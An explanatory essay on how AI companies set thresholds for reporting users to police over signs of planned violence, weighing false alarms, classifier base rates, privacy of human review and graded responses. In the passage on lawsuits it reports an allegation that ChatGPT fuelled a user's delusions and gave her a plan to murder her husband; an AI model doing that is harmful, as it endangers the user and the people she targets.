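An AI company that finds signs of planned violence in a conversation has to decide whether to report the user. Missing a real threat could end in deaths, but a needless report can send police to the home of someone who was writing fiction, venting anger or going through a mental health crisis.

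OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that it gave no breakdown. We can learn little about the threshold from the count alone. If 10% of the referrals concerned real threats, OpenAI reported about 20 dangerous people and 180 harmless ones, and if 50% did, about 100 of each. Even if we knew the split, we would not know how many dangerous users OpenAI did not report.

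Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action against OpenAI alleging that outside companies review users' conversations without their consent. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes another suit against the company, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a plan to murder him. Lowering the threshold for human review leaves fewer plans like the alleged one unread, but it also exposes more private conversations to strangers.

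The cost-loss rule at least makes the choice explicit. Reporting users whenever the probability of a real threat exceeds 10% implies that a justified referral does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm. That good depends on how many of the reported attacks the police can prevent. If they could prevent only one in five instead of all of them, a justified referral would do a fifth as much good, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 36%.

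A classifier's flag cannot justify a referral by itself. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a flag with a hit rate of 94% and a false alarm rate of 1% raises the probability that the flagged user is planning one to about 1 in 10,600. Reaching 10% would take evidence more than a thousand times stronger, such as a named target, a date and an attempt to get a weapon. Someone has to read the conversation to judge such evidence, so the decision depends on how carefully reviewers work through a queue of mostly false flags.

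Police officers could also lose trust in the referrals. With about 200 referrals a quarter spread over many forces, most officers would see too few to learn the PPV from experience. They would be like people who hear a tornado warning twice a year, and might judge the next referral by one memorable mistake or by what they have read about AI. This too is an analogy, since the research on tornado warnings did not involve police.

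Less drastic responses can have lower thresholds because they do less harm when the alarm is false. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence. It also said it is working on ways to intervene, including ending the chat, when a conversation shows that someone is fixated on violence. Together with referral, these steps work like a graded alarm. A 1 in 1,000 probability of violence might justify a cautious answer but not a visit from the police.

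According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To let outsiders judge the referral threshold, the report would need to include how many cases staff considered, what share of the referrals police found credible, and how many users committed violence after staff decided not to report them.
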